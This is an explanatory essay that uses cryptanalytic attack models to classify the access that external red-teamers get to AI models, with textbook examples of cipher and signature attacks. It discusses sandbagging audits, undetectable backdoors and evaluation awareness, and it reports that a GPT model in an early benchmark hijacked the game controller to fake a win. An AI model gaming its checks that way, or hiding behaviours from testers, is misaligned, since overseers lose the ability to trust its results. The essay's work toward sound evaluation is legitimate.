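# Cryptanalytic attack models as a scheme for the access given to AI red-teamers

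## Why evaluator access needs defined levels

In cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, an attack model specifies what an attacker can see and ask. For example, one attacker may only be able to read intercepted messages, while another can feed messages into the encryption machine and study the output. Cryptographers specify the attack model before debating whether a cipher is secure, because the same cipher can resist an eavesdropper but be broken immediately by someone with access to the machine. External evaluators, the people and organisations outside an AI company who test its models, also have very different levels of access. Some get ordinary query access for a few days, and others get versions of the model that are never released to the public. The field has no agreed terms for these differences, so readers often cannot tell whether the results of two test reports are comparable.

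### Ciphers, keys and oracles

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext, and back again. In the classic setting, both directions need the same key, which is secret information shared by the sender and receiver. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) uses the shift cipher as a toy example. The letters are numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, and the key k is a number between 0 and 25. Encryption replaces each letter m with (m + k) mod 26, which moves it k places along the alphabet and wraps round at the end. Decryption subtracts k. With k = 3, "begin the attack now" becomes EHJLQWKHDWWDFNQRZ. An eavesdropper can break this cipher by trying all 26 keys, but serious ciphers have far too many keys for that.

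Trying all 26 keys only works for an eavesdropper who knows that the sender used a shift cipher. Cryptographers routinely assume that the attacker knows the cipher and that only the key is secret. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second rule as requiring that the system must not require secrecy and that its theft by the enemy must cause no trouble. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

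Kerckhoffs's principle has practical advantages. Two people can guard a 100-bit string more easily than a program thousands of times that size, which an insider can leak or an opponent can reverse-engineer. If the key gets out, they can replace it without replacing the software. A company can also give all its staff the same program with different keys. Under the principle, every assessment starts from the same assumption, that the attacker knows everything except the key.

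That still leaves open what the attacker can do with the system. Here cryptographers use the idea of an oracle, an idealised device that answers every permitted query correctly and does nothing else. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university course handout, pictures it as a tamper-proof box: the attacker feeds in plaintexts and reads off ciphertexts, but neither sees nor controls the key inside. The handout's example shows how much the box can matter. A sender encrypts one word, "Yes" or "No", with a strong cipher that always gives the same ciphertext for the same plaintext. An attacker who holds only that ciphertext can do no better than guess. An attacker with the oracle submits "Yes" and compares the result with the intercepted message. If they match, the message was "Yes"; if they differ, it was "No". One query has broken the scheme, although the cipher and the key are the same as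 before. (The repair is to make encryption depend on fresh randomness or a counter, so that, as Bellare and Rogaway explain in *Symmetric Encryption*, one plaintext has many possible ciphertexts.)

An attack model specifies the attacker's access, but not their computing power or what counts as success. Bellare and Rogaway describe an investor who sends a broker an encrypted list of buy and sell decisions, one bit per stock. An attacker who learns only the first bit has not recovered the key or the full message, but knows whether the investor is buying or selling the first stock. A claim that a cipher is "secure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the attacker's access and the attacker's goal.

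Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, made classifying threats the first step in assessing any cryptographic system. They also recommended testing against the stronger attackers, partly for convenience, because many systems that are hard to analyse from ciphertext alone fail immediately once the analyst can see or choose the plaintexts. The argument seems to carry over to AI testing. An evaluator with little time has good reason to want more access than an ordinary attacker would have, since it makes weaknesses quicker to find.

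### What an external evaluator tests

A red-teamer is an evaluator who tests a model by attacking it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe who evaluates frontier models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. METR measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments have their own evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Developers also test their own models, and can see much more of the models' internals. Outsiders check whether the developer's testing is sound, apply their own methods, and add staff and expertise that the developer may lack.

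Evaluators run several kinds of test, three of which matter most for access. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in server software. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its user or quietly sabotages a task. A safeguard test measures whether the protections against harmful output hold up when someone tries to bypass them. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and screening prompts and answers with separate classifiers.

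The three tests call for different access. In a capability test, safeguards are an obstacle because refusals hide what the model can do. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model is nearly useless for a safeguard test, because the evaluator has to attack the protections that real users will meet. In a propensity test, the evaluator wants to read the model's reasoning. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

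### One prompt through a deployed system

Suppose an evaluator asks a commercial model for working attack code against a known flaw in a web server. The request goes through an API (application programming interface), which outside programs use to send prompts and receive answers. The developer can limit the number and rate of these requests.

On the developer's side, the software combines the request with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Ordinary users often cannot see it. An input classifier then screens the request and can stop it before the model ever runs. (The order of these steps varies between systems.)

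If the request gets through, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the neural network transform these lists one after another. Activations are the intermediate numbers this produces, and they differ for every prompt. Weights are the numbers that govern the transformation, which are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse, and an evaluator with permission to fine-tune can try to undo that training.

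At the end of the last layer every token in the model's vocabulary has a score, called a logit. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability of coming next is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of pᵢ. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models first write a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate reasoning, and only then the answer. A developer may show users the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or nothing. Finally an output classifier screens the answer and can withhold it.

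Say the evaluator gets back one sentence: "I can't help with that." It has at least five possible explanations.

- The input classifier stopped the request, and the model never saw it.
- The system prompt contained an instruction to decline such requests.
- The model's own training led it to refuse.
- The model wrote working attack code, and the output classifier replaced it.
- The model could not have written the code, and declined for that reason.

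In a capability test, an evaluator who sees only the output can't tell whether a filter blocked working code or the model was unable to write it, though these are opposite findings. Other permissions would help distinguish them. The classifiers' responses would show whether a filter had stepped in. The system prompt would show whether the model had been told to decline, and the raw chain of thought might show whether it could have written the code. Log-probabilities would show how close the model came to complying. If the first word of a compliant answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who sees only text will see that word about once in a thousand attempts, while one who can read its log-probability will see −6.9 on the first attempt. A developer can grant or refuse each of these permissions separately.

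### One label for two evaluators

The rules in force give little help in choosing a level of access. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU's code for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool. The code commits developers of the most advanced models to give external evaluators "adequate" access, including deeper kinds "as appropriate". The glossary of its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether by best practice, the state of the art or something beyond it. A developer and an evaluator who disagree about access to log-probabilities could both cite that definition. Charnock and colleagues object that the wording does not settle what access means in practice, and that there is no common framework for describing it. Hurel and colleagues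 reached the same view a few months later, after workshops that included evaluators and developers.

People describe evaluator access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or fine-tuning, and white-box access opens the full internals of the model. The black-box level is very broad. Charnock and colleagues include in it plain querying, versions saved at different points in training, helpful-only models, the raw chain of thought, and the ability to switch classifiers off. Its boundary is also uncertain, since Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought under grey-box access.

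Two hypothetical evaluators both have black-box access to the same model. One may send 500 prompts, with the classifiers on, and must submit the complete list before seeing any answers. The other may query the model freely for a month with the classifiers off. At one query a second, the second evaluator could send about 2.6 million queries in thirty days, and each could build on earlier answers. Both cases are plausible. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

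Suppose both evaluators report finding no harmful output. The 500-prompt evaluator's result covers only the prompts on its list. If those prompts were a fair random sample of what users send, zero failures in 500 would put the failure rate below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a determined attacker chooses prompts deliberately, rewriting one that almost works and trying again. The 500-prompt evaluator could not do this. The one-month evaluator could, so its report is much stronger evidence that the model itself will not, or cannot, produce the harmful output.

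The one-month evaluator's access differs in kind from the 500-prompt evaluator's. Because the classifiers were off for the whole month, the one-month evaluator learned nothing about whether they work. If the model had produced attack code on the second day, the finding would not have shown whether any customer could obtain it. The 500-prompt evaluator did test the complete system, though only thinly. The two permissions differ in three ways that the term "black-box" does not specify: the number of queries, whether later queries may depend on earlier answers, and which parts of the system stand between the evaluator and the model.

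The label also doesn't cover what the evaluator knows. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle settles what the attacker is assumed to know, but AI evaluation has no equivalent. One evaluator may receive the system prompt, a description of the classifiers and the developer's own test results, while another may receive only the model's name. A usable description of access would have to list everything the evaluator may query, see, change and know, for how long and under what conditions.

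Cryptanalysts have long classified attacks by the access the attacker has. Their attack models distinguish an attacker who can only read messages from one who can choose them, and queries fixed in advance from queries that depend on earlier answers. Some models also let the attacker work with several related keys instead of one. Can these models supply the distinctions that the term "black-box" leaves out?

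## The attack models of cryptanalysis, from ciphertext-only to related-key

Most of the attack models in use today date from between 1976 and the early 1990s. Diffie and Hellman defined three of them, in which the attacker has only ciphertext, also has some of the matching plaintext, or can choose plaintexts to be encrypted. Later authors added models in which the attacker adapts queries to earlier answers, can have messages decrypted, or works with several related keys.

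### Reading, knowing and choosing plaintexts

In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only intercepted ciphertext and some general knowledge of the language and the kind of message. For example, the letter e makes up about 13 percent of English text, and a business letter probably begins "Dear Sir". The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Cryptanalysis* credits al-Kindi, a scholar in ninth-century Baghdad, with the earliest known account of frequency analysis, which matches the most common symbols in a ciphertext to the most common letters of the language. Given enough text, frequency analysis breaks any cipher that always replaces the same letter with the same symbol. Diffie and Hellman regard a system that falls to a ciphertext-only attack as totally insecure.

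In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has a substantial amount of plaintext with its matching ciphertext, but did not choose the plaintext. Attackers can easily get such pairs, for example when a company encrypts a press release and publishes it a week later, or when an army opens its signals with a stock phrase about the weather, as the German army often did in the Second World War. One matching letter is enough to break the shift cipher. If b (1) became E (4), the key is 4 − 1 = 3. Users of a cipher that resists known-plaintext attacks don't have to keep old messages secret forever or paraphrase them before declassifying them.

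In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker submits plaintexts and examines the resulting ciphertexts. Diffie and Hellman put no limit on the number of plaintexts. They admit that this attack is hard to arrange, but note that someone who sends a competitor a business proposal may get the competitor to encrypt it for headquarters. Their military example is the "identification friend or foe" system, in which a radar sends an aircraft a challenge and the aircraft encrypts it under a secret key and returns it. While the aircraft is over enemy territory, the enemy can also send it challenges and collect the replies.

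Sometimes a single chosen message is enough to confirm a guess. In 1942 US Navy codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals meant Midway Island. They had the base there report in plain language that it was short of water, and soon intercepted a Japanese signal saying that AF was short of water.

In an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can choose each plaintext after seeing the earlier ciphertexts. Diffie and Hellman do not say whether the attacker in a chosen-plaintext attack can do this or must fix the whole list of plaintexts in advance. *Introduction to Cryptanalysis* lists the adaptive attack as a separate model, but Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, define a chosen-plaintext attack as adaptive. A reader therefore has to check which meaning an author intends by "chosen-plaintext attack".

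### The indistinguishability game

None of these definitions settles what counts as a break. The usual standard, semantic security, requires that whatever an attacker can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could have worked out without the ciphertext. Cryptographers normally prove an equivalent condition, which they state as a game between the attacker and a challenger who holds the key. For a cipher with one shared key and a chosen-plaintext attacker, the game runs as follows:

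1. The challenger draws a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends plaintexts to an encryption oracle and receives the ciphertexts, choosing each plaintext in the light of earlier answers.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and gives both to the challenger.
4. The challenger flips a coin to set b to 0 or 1, encrypts m_b, and returns the result, called the challenge ciphertext.
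5. The attacker may go on querying the oracle, even with m₀ and m₁ themselves.
6. The attacker guesses b and wins if the guess is right.

The two messages must have equal length because a ciphertext usually reveals the length of its message. The test is severe because the attacker picks both messages. An attacker who cannot tell which of the two was encrypted is unlikely to learn anything about someone else's message.

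A coin flip wins this game half the time, so the winning rate on its own is misleading. Naor and Yung use the difference between the probabilities of success and failure:

advantage = |Pr[success] − Pr[failure]| = 2 · |Pr[success] − ½|.

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who always wins has an advantage of 1. Winning 60 percent of games gives an advantage of 0.2. (Some definitions omit the factor of 2, which would make this 0.1.) The formula uses the absolute value because an attacker who is nearly always wrong has learned as much as one who is nearly always right, and need only reverse the guess.

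A scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) defines "negligible" in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. A function ε(n) is negligible if, for every constant c, ε(n) ≤ n^(−c) once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible. It is smaller than n^(−10) from n = 59 onwards, and for larger exponents the same happens at a larger n. The function n^(−10) is not negligible, because it never drops below n^(−11).

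The definition suits "efficient" attackers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such an attacker can repeat an attempt many times, but if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, so does the whole series. However, the definition only describes what happens as n grows, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether a 128-bit key is long enough.

Deterministic encryption, which always turns the same plaintext into the same ciphertext, fails the game in step 5 through the same weakness that revealed the "Yes" or "No" message earlier. The attacker asks for the encryption of m₀ and compares it with the challenge, gaining an advantage of 1 with one query.

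With public-key encryption the attacker doesn't need an oracle, because the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a separate private key for decrypting. In *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, Shoup (1998) imagines an eavesdropper who knows that an investor's order to her broker is "buy IBM", "sell IBM" or "hold IBM". The broker uses the original version of RSA, a public-key system that encrypts a number m as m^e mod n, where e and n are public. Take n = 33 and e = 3, far too small for real use, and code the three orders as 2, 3 and 4. Their ciphertexts are 8, 27 and 31. The eavesdropper encrypts all three orders, sees the investor send 27, and knows that she is selling. Since anyone can encrypt with the public key, Naor and Yung treat the chosen-plaintext attack as the weakest one worth considering for public-key systems.

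### Decryption queries before and after the challenge

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions. In Naor and Yung's version, the attacker can do this only until the challenge ciphertext arrives. Cryptographers call this the lunch-break or lunchtime attack, after the scenario of someone using a colleague's decryption machine while the colleague is out, hoping this will help decrypt later messages.

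Rackoff and Simon (1992), in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, considered that time limit artificial. Attackers may learn about ciphertexts through behaviour that looks honest, such as sending messages and watching how the receiver reacts, and they can do this as easily after intercepting their target as before. Rackoff and Simon therefore defined a stronger attack, in which the attacker can keep making decryption queries after receiving the challenge, for any ciphertext except the challenge. Some exclusion is necessary because the attacker could otherwise request the decryption of the challenge.

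Bellare and colleagues call the lunchtime version CCA1 and the stronger version CCA2. They also call CCA1 "non-adaptive", which can be confusing because a CCA1 attacker can choose each query based on earlier decryptions. The queries are non-adaptive only in the sense that they can't depend on the challenge.

ElGamal encryption, another public-key system, shows how much decryption queries can matter. In Shoup's description, all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To illustrate with the small prime 23, each result is its remainder after division by 23. The system also needs a base. If the base is 2, the permitted messages are the eleven different powers of 2 modulo 23: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18.

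- The receiver picks a private key, say z = 3, and publishes h = 2³ = 8.
- To encrypt the message 9, the sender draws a random number, say r = 4. The ciphertext has two parts. One is 2⁴ = 16. The other is 8⁴ × 9, and since 8⁴ = 4096 leaves remainder 2, this is 2 × 9 = 18.
- The receiver gets (16, 18), computes 16³ = 4096, which again leaves 2, and divides: 18 / 2 = 9.

Re-encrypting a candidate message doesn't help the attacker, because the sender draws a new random number each time. With r = 5, the message 9 becomes (9, 6) instead of (16, 18). With a prime hundreds of digits long, ElGamal is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if the well-studied decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard.

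Now suppose the attacker can make decryption queries after the challenge, with m₀ = 9, m₁ = 4 and the challenge (16, 18). The attacker may not submit that pair, so they double the second part. Twice 18 is 36, which is 13 modulo 23, and (16, 13) is a different ciphertext that the oracle has to decrypt. It returns 18, twice the hidden message. The attacker halves it to get 9 and wins with certainty after one decryption query, without finding the private key. A lunchtime attacker could not use this trick, because the query has to be built from the challenge.

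A practical attack can succeed with much less information than a full decryption. Shoup describes Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections. The server kept decrypted messages secret but responded differently depending on whether they had the right format, which gave the attacker one bit of information per query. Bleichenbacher's experiments suggested that between 300,000 and two million queries would decrypt one intercepted message.

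In a related-key attack, the attacker can also obtain encryptions under other keys that have a known or chosen relation to the secret one, such as differing from it in a single bit. This extends the attacker's access beyond a single keyed copy of the cipher.

### Access and goal as separate lists

The clearest separation of access from goals comes from work on digital signatures. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people had been calling signature schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke one. They drew up two lists. The first ranks attacks by access, from weakest to strongest:

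- **Key-only:** the attacker has the public key and nothing more.
- **Known-message:** the attacker also sees signatures on some messages, but did not choose the messages.
- **Generic chosen-message:** the attacker chooses a list of messages to be signed, without regard to whose key will sign them.
- **Directed chosen-message:** the attacker draws up the list after seeing the victim's public key, but before seeing any signatures.
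- **Adaptive chosen-message:** the attacker can choose each message in the light of the public key and all earlier signatures.

The adaptive attack may look far-fetched, but a notary public signs more or less whatever document a client brings in.

The other list ranks what the attacker achieves, from most to least serious:

- **Total break:** the attacker computes the private key.
- **Universal forgery:** the attacker finds another efficient way to sign any message.
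- **Selective forgery:** the attacker forges a signature on one particular message picked in advance.
- **Existential forgery:** the attacker forges a signature on at least one message, with no control over which. The message may be gibberish, and the forgery only a nuisance.

A signature that the attacker obtained from the real signer does not count as a forgery.

Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed the signature schemes of their day, describing each attack by the attacker's goal and access. The results below are for the basic versions of the schemes, without later repairs.

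| Signature scheme | Attacker's access | Best result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman | Key-only | Universal forgery |
| ElGamal | Generic chosen-message | Existential forgery |
| ElGamal | Directed chosen-message | Selective forgery |
| RSA | Directed chosen-message | Selective forgery |
| Rabin | Directed chosen-message | Total break |

Michael Rabin's signature scheme shows the sharpest contrast between attack models. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To sign a message, the owner computes a square root of it modulo n, and anyone can check the signature by squaring it. For an attacker limited to known messages, selective forgery is as hard as factoring n, which nobody knows how to do in practice when n is large.

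An attacker who can choose the message to be signed may be able to recover the private key. Let n = 77, which is 7 × 11. The attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, which is 4 modulo 77, and asks for a signature on 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and the signer cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the signature is 2, the attacker adds it to 9 and gets 11, a secret prime. If it is 75, the sum is 84, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The other two roots reveal nothing, and the attacker tries again with a new number, so each request has an even chance of exposing the private key.

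Rabin suggested adding random padding to each message before signing it, which stops the attack but invalidates the proof that forgery is as hard as factoring. For some years cryptographers believed that no scheme could both resist the attack and have such a proof. The proof shows how to factor n using any machine that forges signatures, and a signer who signs whatever the attacker sends looks like such a machine. Goldwasser and colleagues eventually built a scheme with both properties.

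Encryption has the same structure. Bellare and colleagues, who credit the idea to Moni Naor, pair two goals with three kinds of access (chosen-plaintext, CCA1 and CCA2 attacks) to get six definitions of security. One goal is indistinguishability, as in the game above. The other is non-malleability, which means that an attacker can't turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original. In Shoup's example of the danger, a bidder undercuts a rival's encrypted bid by 10 percent without being able to read it.

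These six cannot all be ranked by strength. A scheme can be non-malleable under chosen-plaintext attack but not indistinguishable under a lunchtime attack, and another scheme can be indistinguishable under a lunchtime attack but malleable under chosen-plaintext attack. Indistinguishability under CCA2, however, implies all the others.

### More permission does not always mean a cheaper attack

The order from ciphertext-only to chosen-plaintext ranks the access an attacker is permitted, not the effort particular attacks require, as the history of DES shows. DES, the US encryption standard from 1977, encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. The two most famous attacks on it require different kinds of access.

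Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's differential cryptanalysis is a chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in selected bits and compares the ciphertexts. Some differences between the ciphertexts occur more often than they would by chance, and the attacker uses these to infer bits of the key. Against full DES, the method needs about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) chosen plaintexts.

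Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis needs only known plaintexts. It uses equations that combine certain bits of the plaintext, ciphertext and key, and that hold slightly more or less than half the time. With enough data, this small bias reveals key bits. In 1994, Matsui recovered a DES key with about 2⁴³ (8.8 trillion) known plaintexts. His attack required less access than differential cryptanalysis, which needs chosen plaintexts, and used one-sixteenth as much data. Known plaintexts are also easier to obtain, although 2⁴³ blocks is still 70 terabytes of text encrypted under one key.

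Permission to choose plaintexts still helps Biham and Shamir's attack a great deal. Their 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts make about 2⁴⁶ pairs with the required difference. With only known plaintexts, the attacker would have to rely on chance. A collection of N random plaintexts contains about N²/2 pairs, of which about one in 2⁶⁴ has that difference, so finding 2⁴⁶ of them would take about 2^55.5 plaintexts, some 360 times as much data. Matsui had a better method, and an attacker who may choose plaintexts can still use it by choosing them at random, so the extra permission can never leave them worse off.

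### Why designers assume a strong attacker

Designers assume that an attacker can have any message encrypted or decrypted, although few real attackers can. They assume this partly because an attacker with more access can ignore the extra and behave like a weaker one. A scheme that is secure against the strong attacker is therefore also secure against the weak one, for the same goal. Security against the weak attacker doesn't imply security against the strong one, and a break under strong access doesn't show that an ordinary attacker could manage it.

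Designers also rarely know where their work will be used. Bellare and colleagues point out that one of the main uses of public-key encryption is as a component in larger protocols, whose builders need it to stay secure whatever they put around it. They also defend the CCA2 model, in which the attacker has a decryption machine but may not use it on the one message that matters, against the complaint that it is artificial. They say that nobody should read the model too literally, and that a very similar situation arises when two computers agree on a temporary key. In SSL, for example, engineers could have changed the protocol to block Bleichenbacher's attack, but as Shoup says, they would first have had to suspect that the encryption was weak.

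The more serious objection was inefficiency. The first scheme with a proof of security against the CCA2 attacker, published in 1991 by Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, was unusable in practice. Shoup estimated that encrypting one short message with it would produce gigabytes of ciphertext. In 1998 he and Ronald Cramer published a scheme with such a proof that needs only about twice the computing time and ciphertext size of ElGamal, which made it hard to argue that protection against the strongest attacker was impractical. Shoup is not neutral about his own scheme, but the factor of two follows from counting the operations.

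### AI models playing the same games

These models are still in everyday use, and AI systems now play the attacker. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) sets AI models 191 code-breaking tasks, most based on schemes submitted to competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. The AI agent gets the scheme's full source code, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. A separate program, the game controller, holds the key and answers queries to named oracles. In the chosen-plaintext game, the agent can call "encrypt". In the chosen-ciphertext game, it can also call "decrypt" on anything except the challenge. Where several games apply, the agent chooses one, which sets both its goal and its access. It then submits a script that must win against fresh keys.

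For the indistinguishability games, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which blind guessing does about 0.1 percent of the time. The rule replaces "negligible" with something a computer can check, but it detects only large advantages. An attacker who wins 60 percent of rounds, which would be a clear break in theory, passes only about 1.6 percent of the time. Detecting smaller advantages takes many more rounds, a trade-off Fluri and colleagues acknowledge.

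GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five main models, broke 32 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and Claude Mythos 5, the strongest, broke 42. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47. Claude Opus 4.8 failed three tasks because it attempted a harder goal, such as recovering the whole key, when the other models succeeded with a simple forgery.

Several of the successful attacks follow the patterns described above. All five models exploited a weakness in the encryption scheme LIMA that works the same way as ElGamal's. LIMA's specification lets an attacker write the same ciphertext in a slightly different form, and the oracle decrypts the altered copy because it isn't identical to the challenge.

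Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found a previously unreported attack on SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering. The attack takes only two encryption queries, whereas a chosen-plaintext attack on DES needed trillions. SpoC-128 skips its first scrambling step when there is nothing to encrypt. One query with an empty message and one with a single block together reveal the cipher's internal state after one reversible step. The attacker reverses that step to recover the 128-bit key.

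Fluri and colleagues also varied the query budget. For the signature scheme AIMer, they let models query its core function on one hidden secret, with a different public input each time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret with unlimited queries, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did so with 150 and with 25, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11. A published attack works with 11 queries in about 33 hours. Mythos 5 failed with unlimited queries, even though extra queries can't have made the task harder, so a single failed run is weak evidence about what a given level of access allows.

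The game measures what it is meant to only if the software enforces the access rules. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the game controller and set up a fake one that reported a win, and the verifier accepted the result. The researchers' own access was also limited. They could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the cryptanalysis tasks, and they could test Mythos 5 only because they were working with researchers at Anthropic.

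## What the attack models correspond to in a test of an AI model

Someone attacking a cipher is trying to learn a secret, usually the key or a message. In a test of an AI model, the evaluator may be looking for the model's weights, a hidden behaviour or objective, or an input that defeats a safeguard, and the attack models translate differently in each case.

### Three candidates for the secret

A model's weights are the closest formal match to a cipher's key. A key picks out one function from a known family of ciphers, and weights pick out one function from all those that a network architecture can compute. Rivest drew the parallel in *Cryptography and Machine Learning* in the early 1990s, describing codebreaking as learning an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) copied neural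 networks by querying them and treated this as a chosen-plaintext attack, with the weights in place of the key.

Their attack works on networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network's output is made up of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on. Suppose a network has one unit and computes f(x) = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6). An attacker who knows its form but not its three numbers queries it at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and gets 0, 0, 6 and 12. The rising segment has slope 6 and reaches zero at x = 2, so the attacker can write f(x) = 6 · max(0, x − 2), which matches the original on every input. For larger networks, Carlini and colleagues recover one layer, remove it and attack the next. They copied a network of about 100,000 parameters for reading handwritten digits with roughly 3 million queries in under an hour, and the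 copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003.

For most safety tests, though, it is wrong to treat the weights as the equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Recovering the key completes the attack, because the attacker can then read every message. An evaluator with white-box access has the weights from the start but still has to find out what the model will do.

A hidden behaviour is closer to what a propensity test looks for. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made such a behaviour the secret in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which then underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Because the red team knew the answer, each guess could be marked right or wrong, as in the indistinguishability game. The blue team could not reliably pick out the underperforming models.

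More queries do not always help a tester find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. In one construction, the supplier adds a signature checker that treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant digits as its signature. The checker reverses the classifier's decision only if the signature is valid, so the supplier can sell rejected applicants the right digits. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing other people's signed applications does not help them make a new one.

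*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of backdoor to language models. Both results concern deliberate sabotage, and there is no reason to expect a behaviour learned in ordinary training to be so well hidden. The results still rule out a general guarantee that enough queries will expose a hidden behaviour.

Unlike a cipher key, an input that defeats a safeguard is a secret that nobody holds. The user of a cipher generated the key and knows it exists, but a developer doesn't know whether any prompt will get bomb-making instructions out of its model, or how many such prompts there are. If an evaluator finds none, the safeguard may be strong or the search may have been poor.

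### From attack models to permissions

Each attack model describes a permission that a developer could grant, though some of the matches are better than others.

| Attack model | What the evaluator may do | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Read outputs without the prompts | Forced |
| Known-plaintext | Read logged prompt–answer pairs | Good |
| Chosen-plaintext, fixed in advance | Submit a complete batch of prompts before seeing any answer | Good |
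| Adaptive chosen-plaintext | Query interactively | Good |
| Chosen-ciphertext | Submit their own text to an output classifier | Loose |
| Related-key | Query several versions of the same model | Depends on how the versions differ |

A codebreaker with only ciphertext cannot read it, whereas someone who collects AI-written posts from a social network can read the posts but lacks the prompts. They can see that the model wrote propaganda, but not whether a user simply asked for it or had to get round a safeguard first.

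Logged pairs are a much better match for known plaintext, since in both cases somebody else chose the inputs. They are enough for some purposes. According to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, input and output data may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether an application has discriminated unlawfully. Logs are less useful in a safeguard test, because the only attacks they contain are ones users have already tried.

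A fixed batch corresponds to a non-adaptive chosen-plaintext attack. Goldwasser and colleagues' 1988 distinction between generic and directed attacks on signatures is also useful here. A standard benchmark is generic because it puts the same harmful requests to every model. An evaluator who reads the system prompt before writing the batch is closer to a directed attacker, since they can tailor the requests to that model, though they still can't react to its answers.

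Interactive querying corresponds to an adaptive attack. A developer could offer something in between, such as five batches of 200 prompts, with time to study the answers after each. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) uses this sort of attack model, limiting the attacker to a constant number of rounds. The attacker can still train a substitute model on the answers and attack that, but can't make tens of thousands of queries one after another, each depending on the last.

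How useful these permissions are depends on what counts as a prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses "black-box access" to mean choosing the input tokens and receiving a sampled continuation. That includes ordinary API access, but also having the model continue a half-written user message, which is not a standard feature. A model trained to keep a secret may be more likely to reveal it when writing the user's side of a conversation. An evaluator who can only type into a chat box can't test this, however many queries they have.

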